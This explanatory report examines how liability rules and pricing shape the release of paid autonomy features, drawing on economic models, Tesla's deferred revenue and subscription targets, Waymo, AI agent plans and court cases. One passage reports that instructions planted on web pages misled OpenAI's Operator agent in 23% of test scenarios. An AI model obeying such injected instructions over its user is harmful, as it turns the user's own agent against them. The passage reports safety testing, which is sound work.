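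Geistfeld adds that a monopoly would make the same choice if its safety costs per unit are constant and its buyers are identical and well informed. Leaving out the sensor would save the monopoly $300 but reduce what buyers will pay by $1,000. More recently, Tsoy found that an AI supplier can pass liability on to its business customers through higher fees, which follows the same logic.

Real buyers differ, so Spence's problem of the marginal buyer returns. The theoretical article *Product safety, contracts, and liability* finds that when buyers differ in certain ways, a firm will disclaim liability in its contracts and spend too little on safety.

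### Buyers who misjudge the risk

A seller that isn't liable responds to the risk buyers believe they face. If buyers think a $300 sensor saves them only $200, the seller will leave it out. A liable seller would still include it, because the sensor saves the seller $1,000 whatever buyers believe. Buyers who overestimate a risk can push sellers to spend too much on safety, but Geistfeld sees little reason to regulate against that.

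Legal scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from psychologists' work on how people judge product risks. They agree that people tend to overestimate risks that someone brings to their attention. Geistfeld favors the view that buyers usually underestimate product risks, because most of these risks don't get that attention. Experience doesn't help much when accidents are rare. If a defect raises the chance of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, an owner could use the product for a long time without noticing the difference. The same would apply to a driver who judges a car by a few months of uneventful trips.

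Even a buyer who knows the risk exactly may not pay to reduce it. Health insurers don't usually adjust premiums based on the products a customer buys, so a fully insured buyer saves nothing by choosing a safer product.

### Harm outside the bargain

Neutrality also fails when the product harms people who are neither buyers nor sellers. In the earlier invented example, 100,000 subscribers would each pay up to $2,400 a year for an unsupervised tier that does $300 million of harm. Suppose half of that harm falls on subscribers and half on third parties. Each subscriber expects to lose $1,500, so an informed subscriber will pay at most $900.

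| Who pays for the harm | Price | Revenue | Vendor pays | Vendor's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers bear their own losses; third parties get nothing | $900 | $90 million | Nothing | Gains $90 million |
| Vendor compensates subscribers; third parties get nothing | $2,400 | $240 million | $150 million | Gains $90 million |
| Vendor compensates everyone | $2,400 | $240 million | $300 million | Loses $60 million |

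In the first two rows the vendor releases the tier, although society loses $60 million a year. Subscribers' caution lowers the price but does not protect pedestrians. The vendor would withhold the tier only if it had to pay for more than 60% of the $150 million in harm to third parties, because it gains $90 million from the release.

Making subscribers compensate third parties would also stop the release, if subscribers understood their liability. They would refuse to buy because the $3,000 liability would exceed their $2,400 benefit.

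The two failures can occur together. If subscribers expected to lose only $500 each, they would pay $1,900, and a vendor with no liability would earn $190 million from the same harmful product.

### Users who also have to take care

Making the vendor pay for every loss would correct both failures, but it could make users careless. In *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, Cooper and Ross (1985) model products whose performance depends on both the buyer and the seller to explain why warranties cover only part of the loss. A full warranty gives the buyer little reason to be careful, but without any warranty, the seller has little reason to build a good product if buyers can't judge its quality.

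Suppose the vendor of a coding agent can spend $100 per customer on a better automated action check, which prevents $300 of expected harm. The customer can spend $40 worth of time reviewing the agent's work, which prevents another $100. Neither can see how careful the other is. If the vendor's liability share is *s* and the customer bears the rest,

- the vendor improves the check if 300*s* > 100, so *s* has to be above one-third;
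- the customer reviews the work if 100(1 − *s*) > 40, so *s* has to be below 0.6.

Both act when the share is one-half, but the customer stops reviewing when it is 1. If the review cost $80 of the customer's time, it would still be worth doing, but the customer would do it only if *s* were below 0.2, and there would be no single share at which both would act.

Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, show that changing warranty coverage over time can sometimes solve the problem completely. Another solution is to have products record how people use them. For example, a carmaker could cover crashes in full only when the car's camera shows that the driver was watching the road.

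The argument for leaving some of the loss with the user is weaker for an unsupervised tier, because the user can do less to prevent it. An owner asleep in the back of a driverless car can't prevent a crash by being more careful, though they may still be responsible for maintaining the car.

Full vendor liability can also be an expensive way to compensate buyers. Geistfeld notes that a health insurer usually pays once a patient submits the bills, but a claim against a seller requires proof that the product caused the injury.

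### Companies that can't afford to pay

A company can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. A company in that position may take on activities that are too dangerous and spend too little on making them safe.

Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets could sell an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company expects to pay only $500,000 because it can't pay more than its assets. Its effective liability share is 5%, even if the law makes it fully liable. If the agent earns $3 million a year in profit before liability, the company will sell it. It will also turn down a $2 million safeguard that halves the risk, because the safeguard prevents $5 million of expected harm but saves the company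 only $250,000.

Shavell considers several remedies:

- **Compulsory insurance.** A fair premium for the start-up would be $10 million, which would stop it from selling the agent. But if the insurer can't tell whether a company uses a safeguard, the company has no reason to pay for one, and may be less careful than when its own assets were at risk.
- **Minimum assets.** This rule keeps out companies that couldn't pay for a disaster, including some that could easily pay for the harm they are likely to do. In one of Shavell's examples, a chemical plant could do several million dollars of damage, but its expected damage is only about $100,000.
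- **Safety regulation.** The company has to take the required precautions whatever its assets. It doesn't pay for the harm that remains, though, so it may still do too much of the activity.

The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a company liable only if it fails to meet a required standard of care. Meeting the standard frees the company from liability, so it may be worthwhile even for a company with limited assets.

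A large carmaker can pay for ordinary crashes, so this limit matters more for start-ups and for very large disasters.

### How liability changes the launch date

*Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2022) studies how liability affects both the safety of a driverless car and when it goes on sale. It models a single company whose driverless car competes with ordinary cars. At each moment the company decides how much to spend on safety and what to charge. The company launches the car once it is safe enough that some buyers will pay at least its cost, including expected liability.

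The company pays a fixed share of the damage from each accident. Buyers pay only part of the rest, because some are insured and others can't afford it, and other people pay what is left. If buyers paid all of the rest, a change in price would cancel out any shift in liability, as in the neutrality result.

The figures here come from the article's 2020 draft, in which Dawid and Muehlheusser fit the model to the US car market. Every 100 ordinary cars have 7.4 accidents a year, with average damage of about $39,000. A share of zero means the company faces no more liability than the maker of an ordinary car.

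| Company's share | Launch | Accidents per 100 cars a year at launch | Long-run safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Earliest | 12 | Better than ordinary cars |
| 0.29 | After about 7.3 years | About 9 | Better still |
| Above 0.29 | Never | None | None |

The 9 follows from the formula for the launch point. Stricter liability makes the first cars safer but slows their development. Before launch, the company has no accidents to pay for, and future liability reduces the profit it expects from each car, so it spends less on safety. Once it sells many cars, each safety improvement saves it a lot in liability, so it spends more. Under the strictest rule, it takes 20 years to produce the safest cars.

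Whether the delay leads to more deaths depends on how safe the delayed cars would have been. If they had 12 accidents per 100 cars each year, replacing 100,000 ordinary cars with them would add 4,600 accidents a year. If the rate later fell to 6, the same replacement would prevent 1,400 a year. It would then take more than three years at the lower rate to offset one year at the launch rate. An early launch can still save lives overall if the company sells few cars at first and improves them quickly.

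Dawid and Muehlheusser find that a share of zero produces the greatest total benefit, but their total also includes what buyers gain from being driven. By that measure, a launch can be worthwhile at 9.6 accidents per 100 cars, although ordinary cars have 7.4. Someone who cared only about injuries could prefer a later launch.

In the model, a negligence rule does better than giving the company any fixed share of liability. The company speeds up its safety work because it is free from liability once it reaches the standard. The best standard allows a launch at about 8.5 accidents per 100 cars. A legal minimum for safety has similar effects. Unless the standard is very high, neither rule makes the car safer in the long run than it would be if the company had no liability.

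Dawid and Muehlheusser picked a cost of safety research that would produce a cutoff between 0 and 1, so the cutoff of 0.29 is not an estimate of how much liability carmakers can bear. They also assumed how fast spending reduces accidents, and the company in their model has no rival working on a driverless car.

In this model, price is mainly a result of the other conditions. It rises as the car becomes safer, because buyers will pay more, and it is higher under stricter liability. Someone who saw only the price couldn't tell whether greater safety or stricter liability had raised it.

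Evidence from other industries suggests that liability can both improve safety and hold back new products. Geistfeld describes a 1987 survey of 101 senior executives at large US companies. Over half of the companies had added safety features because of liability, and about 20% had decided not to introduce new products. Dawid and Muehlheusser cite two studies of medical innovation with opposite results. In one, suppliers innovated less after legal reforms reduced liability. In the other, suppliers to makers of medical implants innovated much less when their liability increased. None of this research concerns autonomy tiers.

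### Agents that use other companies' websites

An agent's mistake can start with the model, the software built around it, the business that uses it or the person supervising it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a party with no liability for such mistakes is likely to spend too little on preventing them. Under current rules, the person who approves an agent's last step may be liable for an error caused by its memory system, while the designer of that system is not.

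The websites an agent visits can also affect safety, by blocking it. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether an agent may act in a user's account, for example by comparing products on a shopping site. They compare three arrangements:

- **Platform control.** The website can block any agent. This helps it prevent fraud and overload, but users and agent vendors invest less in automation that the site could later shut off.
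- **User control.** Users have a right to send an agent. They and the vendor invest more, but some of the risk still falls on the website and on other people. The vendor gets only a third of the benefit from reducing it.
- **Certified delegation.** The website can't refuse an agent just because it is automated if the agent meets a published risk standard. It can still block the others.

Using invented figures, Zhang and Xu report that total welfare falls short of the ideal by 19.5% under platform control, 17.5% under user control and 9.5% under certified delegation. Putting their investment figures into their formulas gives slightly larger losses of about 21%, 19% and 12%.

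Little of this gain comes from safety. In an illustration based on online shopping, certification adds $3.73 billion a year through more productive investment and only $0.05 billion through lower risk. The model uses a single number for an agent's usefulness and its safety, so it leaves out the main worry about paid autonomy, which is that in practice a vendor could make an agent more useful without making it safer.

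The vendor may also decide that certification isn't worth the cost. Its reward for qualifying is one-sixth of the value that it and the user could create without the website's cooperation. The standard that works best in the model is stricter than the vendor would choose to meet, so Zhang and Xu suggest also offering subsidies, lower access fees or reduced liability.

Their model does not determine who should be liable, but they propose that vendors be liable for actions the user did not authorize, websites for negligent security, users for fraudulent instructions, and certifiers for grossly negligent reviews.

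Certification resembles the negligence rule in *Smart Products* because, under either one, a vendor gains a lot by meeting a fixed standard and little more by exceeding it. Certification could also raise prices, since customers would probably pay more for an agent that works on more websites.

### Why price would still matter under good law

Even if the law made vendors pay for all the harm they cause, the price would still affect how much they gain from each step toward autonomy. In the version of the example where all $300 million of harm falls on third parties, suppose a safety program costing $50 million a year would cut that harm to $100 million. Subscribers value the tier at $240 million a year, so with the program it would have a net benefit to society of $90 million a year. The table shows the vendor's most profitable choice at three prices, assuming all 100,000 subscribers buy.

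| Extra price per year | Vendor pays all the harm | Vendor pays 20% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | Runs the program and releases; gains $90 million | Releases without the program; gains $180 million |
| $1,200 | Does not release | Releases without the program; gains $60 million |
| $400 | Does not release | Does not release |

Under full liability, the high price makes it profitable to release a safe product that the vendor would otherwise abandon. When the vendor pays only 20% of damages, the same price encourages it to release a dangerous one. The safety program would then reduce the vendor's liability by only $40 million, which is less than the program costs, so charging more for the product doesn't give the vendor a reason to run it.

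The models give different results on whether a higher price also leads to more safety spending once a product is on sale. In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, a safer car attracts more buyers, and each extra buyer is worth more to the company when it earns more profit per car. In Tsoy's model, a supplier that can charge more because its AI saves more labor does no extra safety training.

Liability could also be low for reasons other than the statute. Some victims never find out what harmed them, and some vendors can't afford to pay damages. A start-up with few assets may therefore act as if its liability were low, even where the law makes it liable for all the harm it causes.

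## Does charging for autonomy bring it to market sooner?

A company that can charge extra for an unsupervised tier gives up revenue for every month it keeps testing. Suppose the tier would bring in *R* a month in new revenue and cost the vendor *sH* a month for its share of the harm. Suppose also that one more month of testing would cut the expected cost of a failed launch by *D*. Waiting another month pays if

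*sH* + *D* > *R*.

With invented figures of $5 million for *sH*, $10 million for *D* and $20 million for *R*, the vendor releases the tier now. If *R* were $10 million, the vendor would keep testing until another month of testing was worth less than $5 million. A higher price therefore brings the release forward, if nothing else changes.

*R* includes only new revenue, though, so it falls from $20 million to $10 million if half of the customers paid for the tier years ago. A vendor that sells autonomy in advance should therefore have less reason to hurry than one that charges by the month or by the ride. This prediction is hard to test because companies that charge in these different ways also differ in their technology, funding and regulators.

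### Money for features that do not exist yet

Tesla has charged for Full Self-Driving since 2016, but private owners still have to watch the road. Charging early let Tesla sell the feature before the car could drive itself unsupervised, but it did not bring a driverless car to market sooner.

A company can't count a payment as revenue until it has delivered what the customer paid for. Suppose a buyer pays $8,000, of which $5,000 is for features that work now and $3,000 is for features still to come. The company books $5,000 as revenue and $3,000 as deferred revenue, which is a liability. When it delivers the missing features, the $3,000 becomes revenue. The company receives no new cash, but its reported profit rises by most of the $3,000 because it has already booked much of the development cost.

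In its 2025 annual report, Tesla applies this rule to its driving software: it books the revenue when it delivers the functionality, and spreads the part that pays for maintenance over time. The report gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred at the start of the year | 3,536 | 3,599 |
| Added by new sales | 1,343 | 1,083 |
| Adjustments | −92 | 141 |
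| Booked as revenue | −1,188 | −956 |
| Deferred at the end of the year | 3,599 | 3,867 |

The totals also cover internet access, free charging and software updates, and Tesla does not say how much belongs to Full Self-Driving. By 31 March 2026 the balance had reached $4.00 billion, according to Tesla's quarterly filing (2026). The company expected to record $941 million of that as revenue within a year, leaving about $3.06 billion for later.

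Releasing a feature can visibly improve a quarter's results. In the third quarter of 2024, Tesla booked $326 million of revenue from Full Self-Driving. Fortune (2024) reported that near the end of the quarter, the company released the software to some Cybertruck owners and let customers summon their cars across parking lots. Tesla listed these releases among the reasons for its higher profit, according to Automotive Dive. In the second quarter of 2026, Tesla reported operating income of $0.4 billion, so booking another $326 million would have raised it by roughly 80%.

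Being able to book deferred revenue when a feature ships gives a company a real reason to release something before a quarter ends, although the timing in 2024 could be a coincidence. It is a weaker reason to release an unsupervised tier, because a company with a large deferred balance can work through it by releasing a series of supervised features. Tesla could book revenue for its two 2024 features even though both needed human supervision.

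Advance sales may even give Tesla a reason to delay. The company has acknowledged that cars with its older Hardware 3 computer can't support unsupervised driving, according to a shareholder question that Lambert quotes. Once newer cars can drive themselves, owners of the older ones will have a much stronger case for a free computer or a refund. Tesla has not announced a remedy, so outsiders can't calculate the cost.

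### Ten million subscriptions

Musk's pay now depends partly on how many people subscribe to Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Under the award that shareholders voted on in November 2025, he can earn up to 12% of Tesla's voting shares over ten years, according to the pay consultancy Meridian (2025). To earn the full award, he must raise the company's market value from about $1 trillion to $8.5 trillion and meet several operating targets, including 10 million active Full Self-Driving subscriptions and 1 million robotaxis.

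The first target sounds like a bet on autonomy, but it doesn't require any. Tesla counts supervised subscriptions toward it, and also counts people who bought the package outright, as long as their car is still active. In an interview about the award, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, described the goal as 10 million paid subscriptions. Lambert lists the totals Tesla has reported under this definition:

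| Quarter | Active "subscriptions" | Added since the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.04 million | |
| Q4 2025 | 1.10 million | 60,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.28 million | 180,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.48 million | 200,000 |
| Q3 2026 | 1.74 million | 260,000 |

If Tesla kept adding 260,000 a quarter, it would reach 10 million in about eight years, within the award's ten-year period. If the total kept growing by 67% a year, it would take about three and a half years. Either way, Musk could meet this target before any customer's own car drove unsupervised. The robotaxi target is different, because Tesla can't run a million taxis profitably with an employee in each one.

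The subscription target gives Tesla a reason to sign up more drivers for the supervised tier. Lambert reports that Tesla has offered a free year of the software with new Model 3 and Model Y orders, and a free month to people who rent out their Teslas through Turo. Tesla says that over 75% of new North American deliveries came with a subscription, but it doesn't define that share, and every new car includes a free month. Stumpf reports that, according to Elluswamy, people were signing up even so, and that just over half of the 1.74 million now pay monthly. Tesla has promised to publish cancellation rates later.

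If all 870,000 of those monthly payers would pay $200 more a month for unsupervised driving (the difference between Tesla's two subscription prices), Tesla would lose about $174 million in revenue for each month of delay. This rough estimate excludes the other 870,000 or so, who have already paid. The true figure must be far lower, because the first release will work only inside Tesla's taxi zones and only on newer cars.

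The Canadian investor group SHARE (2025) urged shareholders in a letter to vote against the pay award. SHARE argued that the board's determination to keep Musk had, among other things, delayed progress on full self-driving. This argument comes from opponents in a proxy fight and concerns the board's oversight more than the subscription target.

### Names that run ahead of the product

A carmaker can charge for a level of autonomy it hasn't reached if the product's name suggests that it has. In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of doing this with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It objected in particular to a line in Tesla's advertising about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

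In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was misleading. It threatened to suspend Tesla's license to sell cars in the state for 30 days unless the company corrected the marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of the larger package, and after the threat it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The threat may also help explain why Tesla stopped including free lane centering, which it had called Autopilot, in January. The department dropped the threat in February 2026, and Tesla sued that month to overturn the finding.

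The case took more than three years and ended without a suspension. Tesla sold the package throughout, at prices of up to $15,000.

German officials got a name change more quickly because Tesla wanted their support for approval across the EU. On 6 October 2026 the transport ministry called "Full Self-Driving Supervised" misleading, since the driver must always pay attention and remains fully responsible. Tesla had already offered to rename it "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). The two sides also agreed that the system could exceed the speed limit by up to 10%, compared with up to 50% for the version approved in the Netherlands. In return, Germany will support EU-wide approval.

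Tesla still promises on its new German page that the car will drive "almost anywhere" under supervision, and the page ends with a section on the autonomous future. The company still uses the old name in the United States.

A company that can sell a system under the name of a higher level of autonomy has less need to deliver that level, so strict rules on names could make it work harder to develop one that qualifies. The rules could also cut the revenue that pays for the work. In Germany, giving up the name may well bring the supervised tier to market sooner, since it won Tesla an ally in Brussels. Comparing how many European customers subscribe before and after October would give some idea of what the name was worth, provided Tesla kept the price and features the same.

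### Waymo, which charges by the ride

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, charges passengers for each trip. It doesn't sell its software to car owners or take money for features it might add later. It opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, more than five years before Tesla's taxis first carried the public without a safety monitor. It has since added cities one at a time and now operates commercially in eight states, according to *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026).

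The order of events fits the prediction about advance sales. Waymo saves on drivers only once it removes them, whereas Tesla collected thousands of dollars per car without removing the driver. But Waymo also started years earlier, uses lidar and detailed maps, and only has to make its cars work in places it has chosen. Alphabet can also fund it from search and cloud profits, as Ehsan points out, so Waymo can afford to wait for revenue however it charges.

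Waymo's record in 2026 shows that charging by the ride doesn't keep a company from releasing a feature too soon. On 11 November, California barred its driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, though it says there were no collisions or injuries (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026). By the end of November, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

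The pause went further than California's order, and Waymo immediately lost revenue because it is paid by the ride and earns nothing on routes it has closed. Tesla's subscribers would keep paying after the company withdrew a feature, at least until they canceled. By this reasoning, per-ride pricing gives a company a stronger financial reason not to pause, but Waymo did so anyway. It may have expected other states to follow California. It also kept its city service, which provides more than half a million rides a week.

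Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. This is good reason to think Waymo did not, on the whole, launch before its cars were safer than human drivers. But because the figure averages over years of driving, it can't show how safe the cars were in their first months in each city, or whether Waymo launched as early as it safely could have.

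| | Tesla's private cars | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| When the customer pays | Before delivery until 2026, now monthly | After each ride |
| First charge to the public for the technology | 2016, for a promise | When it began selling rides |
| Unsupervised use | Promised for Q2 2027 | Since 2020 |
| Immediate cost of withdrawing a feature | Little | Lost fares |

### How long agents stay on expensive plans

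AI companies have launched several agents on expensive plans first, and the waits have been much shorter. Operator took about six months to move from OpenAI's $200 plan to its $20 plan, and dots took nine weeks. Cognition cut the entry price of Devin from $500 to $20 in about four months. Claude Code's auto mode, which has never had its own surcharge, took about five months to go from a Team preview to the default on Pro. The three products that launched at high prices didn't spread consistently faster or slower than auto mode, but a sample of four products from three companies would reveal only a very large difference.

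It's harder to say whether the expensive plans brought the first release forward. If OpenAI would otherwise have held Operator back until it could serve every $20 subscriber, the $200 plan gave some people the agent six months sooner. If OpenAI would instead have run a free invitation-only trial, the price didn't affect the date.

Dots are the best evidence that a higher price can bring an agent to market sooner, because OpenAI said they needed a lot of computing power. An agent that costs $50 a month to run would lose money on a $20 plan but not on a $100 one. A company can therefore sell it to $100 subscribers immediately and wait for running costs to fall before offering it to $20 subscribers. In that case, the higher price allows an earlier release by covering the cost of computing, but it doesn't make the agent any safer or riskier.

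OpenAI published safety tests of Operator, but it ran them before the first sale. In the system card, the safety report released at launch, instructions planted on web pages still misled the model in 23% of 31 test scenarios. That figure excludes the effect of a monitor that OpenAI added to catch such attacks. In July 2025, OpenAI published a new system card for ChatGPT agent, which used a new model. The $20 subscribers therefore got a different system from the one Pro users had spent six months trying. What OpenAI learned from Pro users about people's habits would carry over to the new system, but their evidence about how often the agent failed would do so less well.

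How much OpenAI could learn about dots from nine weeks with Pro users depends on the number of users. In the earlier example, a fault causes one serious accident in every 10,000 months of use. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such accident, a company needs about 30,000 months of use, which is 5,000 users over six months or about 14,500 over nine weeks. OpenAI may have had many more users than that, but a company with a few hundred customers on its top plan would learn very little about rare accidents by waiting two months.

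### Competition, investors and readiness

Competition, rather than price, could explain much of the speed. OpenAI moved dots to its $20 plan while Meta was selling a rival. BYD put driver assistance on its whole range at no extra charge, so a carmaker will sometimes release automation widely just to sell cars. Competition and price are hard to separate, because a company that fears losing subscribers is also protecting the revenue from them. The difference should show when a rival cuts its price to zero. The extra revenue from an autonomy tier then shrinks, which should slow the release if that revenue is the main motive, but the release should speed up if the main motive is competition.

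Investors probably matter more to Tesla than subscribers do. Ehsan puts the company's market value at $1.68 trillion and its share price at about 196 times the earnings analysts expect for 2027. A 1% fall in the shares would reduce that value by almost $17 billion, more than four times the deferred balance and about sixteen times what monthly subscribers pay each year. The share price also responds more to hopes for driverless cars than to car sales. It rose 33% in September 2025 after a weak half-year for deliveries, as Fortune (2025) reported, then fell on the day Tesla announced a record quarter.

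Investors pay for expectations, however, and a company can raise those by naming a date, so pressure from investors may bring the announcement forward by years but the product by much less. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". He added that availability would depend on regulators, according to trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026), which also notes his history of predictions that Tesla failed to meet.

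Musk was more careful at the same meeting about letting private owners run driverless taxis. He said letting everyone recover a stuck car remotely would be dangerous, and "we have to be careful about the expansion". Tesla is therefore holding back at least one thing it could charge for. It also gives up driverless fares in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its taxis still carry safety drivers. Lambert attributes that to Tesla's reluctance to give California the data the state requires from companies testing anything above Level 2.

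The simplest explanation for Tesla's ten-year delay is that the software wasn't good enough. The 2016 version could not have driven itself, whatever Tesla charged for it. Version 15, which Tesla says will eventually run unsupervised in customers' cars, began reaching North American drivers only on 21 November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Tesla says version 15 handles critical safety situations 25 times better than the previous version. Even the company's own taxis have driven only about 2 million unsupervised miles, less than 1% of Waymo's total, and they mostly drive on slow roads in small zones.

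Price could still affect when a company considers its technology ready, because someone there has to decide how many crashes per million miles are few enough. Once the technology was close, price would probably move a launch by months, but could hardly move it by a decade.

Tesla's change in pricing is the closest thing to a test. Since February 2026, all new American customers have been subscribers, and Tesla could raise their fee once they no longer had to supervise the car. If new revenue determines how soon Tesla releases autonomy, the change should have made it more eager to release. But in October it postponed the release to customers' cars until the second quarter of 2027. One postponement doesn't refute the idea, because the software may have needed more time, and Tesla might have postponed further under the old prices.

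## Who pays when a paid autonomous system causes harm?

A company deciding when its product is safe enough to sell has to estimate how much of the harm it will pay for. That depends mostly on the level of autonomy it claims, who was hurt and which country's law applies. Customers pay more when they no longer have to watch the system, but the fee directly affects what the vendor owes only in AI companies' contracts, where it often sets the limit on damages.

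### Level 2 and the Benavides verdict

Under Tesla's US agreement for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which appears on its *Anti-Corruption Policy* page, subscribers accept that they and anyone else they allow to drive are "always responsible for the safe operation of the vehicle". In a dispute, Tesla will reimburse at most one monthly payment, currently $99. Subscribers also give up their right to a judge or jury unless they opt out by letter within 30 days, though they can still use small claims court.

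The $99 limit may not hold after an injury. The commercial code in nearly every US state presumes it is unfair for a seller of consumer goods to exclude damages for physical injury, although a court might not count a software subscription as goods. In the Irish version of Tesla's agreement, the clause on how the features work preserves the company's mandatory liability for defects. In any case, the agreement doesn't bind people who haven't accepted it, such as pedestrians.

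The victims in *Benavides v. Tesla* were bystanders. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV on the shoulder. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026). CleanTechnica (2025) reported from the car's data that McGee had set the cruise control to 45 miles per hour and then sped up himself. He said the car gave him no warning.

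The plaintiffs claimed defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). None of these claims depends on what McGee paid for the software. The court let the main design claims go to trial, holding that a jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could turn it on where it was not designed to work (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*).

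The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more features, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla:

- a map-based limit to stop Autopilot from working on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

The first two would also have made Autopilot less convenient, though that isn't evidence of why Tesla left them out.

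In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the parents' suffering at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), making Tesla's share about $19.5 million. Tesla's share of Angulo's damages was $23.1 million, which implies a full value of $70 million. The total is therefore about $129 million, of which Tesla owes $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

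Tesla has appealed. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's compensatory damages. The outcome will make a large difference to Tesla's liability share:

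| Result of the appeal | Tesla pays | Tesla's share of the $129 million |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $242.6 million | 1.88 |
| The court cuts punitive damages to three times compensatory | $170.4 million | 1.32 |
| The court removes punitive damages only | $42.6 million | 0.33 |
| Tesla wins outright | Nothing | 0 |

A share above 1 means Tesla pays more than the harm the jury found, which could make up for other cases in which it pays little. Fortune reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, and that many similar cases had been dismissed or settled before trial. If Tesla paid $242.6 million in one of ten equally serious cases and nothing in the others, its share across all ten would be about 0.19.

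The Chamber argues that the verdict will make companies abandon new safety technology. It says the three features weren't standard in 2019, and that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for no reason and cause a rear-end crash. However, GM had sold Super Cruise since 2017 with a driver-facing camera and a map that restricted it to certain highways. The Chamber's argument about causation is stronger. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, and the Chamber says the plaintiffs found no 2019 car that would have prevented the crash.

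Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If fault were divided as in that verdict, a driver who sued Tesla would collect nothing in most states. Tesla may therefore have to pay a bystander tens of millions of dollars but owe nothing to the subscriber who was driving. A US carmaker with a Level 2 system may find it easier to avoid paying its own customers than third parties, although critics of paid autonomy worry most about harm to third parties.

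### What Mercedes and BMW accepted at Level 3

At Level 3 the driver may look away, so it is harder for the maker to blame them for doing so. Mercedes charged American customers $2,500 a year for Drive Pilot, which worked in heavy traffic on some freeways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 miles per hour. In Germany, Mercedes raised the limit to 95 kilometers per hour at the end of 2024, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW introduced its Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024 for €6,000, for use at up to 60 kilometers per hour on motorways with physically separated lanes.

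In 2022, press reports said Mercedes would take legal responsibility for crashes while its Drive Pilot system was driving. In practice, the promise covered malfunctions that occurred while the driver was using the system as instructed. A driver who ignored a request to take over could still be at fault.

German law does not make the manufacturer pay first either. After a crash with either company's system, a claim would normally go through these steps:

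1. The victim claims from the car's registered keeper, who is liable for injuries even without having done anything wrong.
2. The keeper's insurer pays.
3. The car's stored data show whether the human or the system was driving.
4. If a defect in the system caused the crash, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

In 2017, Germany legalized automated driving that lets the driver look away from the road, and doubled the limit on the keeper's liability for injuries in crashes during such driving to €10 million. A BMW buyer who paid €6,000 for this feature therefore still had to insure the car against harm it caused, while BMW was liable only if a defect was proven.

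Both companies dropped Level 3 from these cars in 2026. BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, and Mercedes removed its system because of low interest, according to heise online. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* adds that the system needed expensive lidar and did not work at normal motorway speeds. Neither account gives liability as a reason for the withdrawal.

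Liability could still have been part of the cost. BMW's replacement is a Level 2 system that drives hands-free at up to 130 kilometers per hour, and electrive expected it to cost about €1,450, which is about €4,550 less than the Level 3 system. In an invented example, an owner uses the Level 3 system for 3,000 kilometers a year over eight years, and crashes caused by the system do 5 cents of harm per kilometer. Paying for all of that harm would cost BMW €1,200, or about a quarter of the price difference. At traffic-jam speeds, the hardware may well have cost more than the liability.

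With the change, BMW's customers pay less and take back full responsibility for the driving. This is the clearest case among carmakers of price and responsibility moving together. It doesn't show that one caused the other, because the sensors and the speed limit changed too.

### Who insures a private Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab drives itself, but private buyers are left to arrange their own insurance. The $299 subscription covers the driving software, maintenance and towing, but not insurance, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026). Muller obtained the initial sales agreements for *Tesla's Cybercab* (2026) and found it unclear how Tesla and the owner would divide liability after a crash, or which companies would insure the car.

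The owner has little control over the risk they are insuring. Tesla can change where the car may operate, and it generally forbids owners to lend the car unless they ride along. An owner who sells the car without Tesla's permission faces a penalty of at least $50,000, and Tesla can disable the car remotely.

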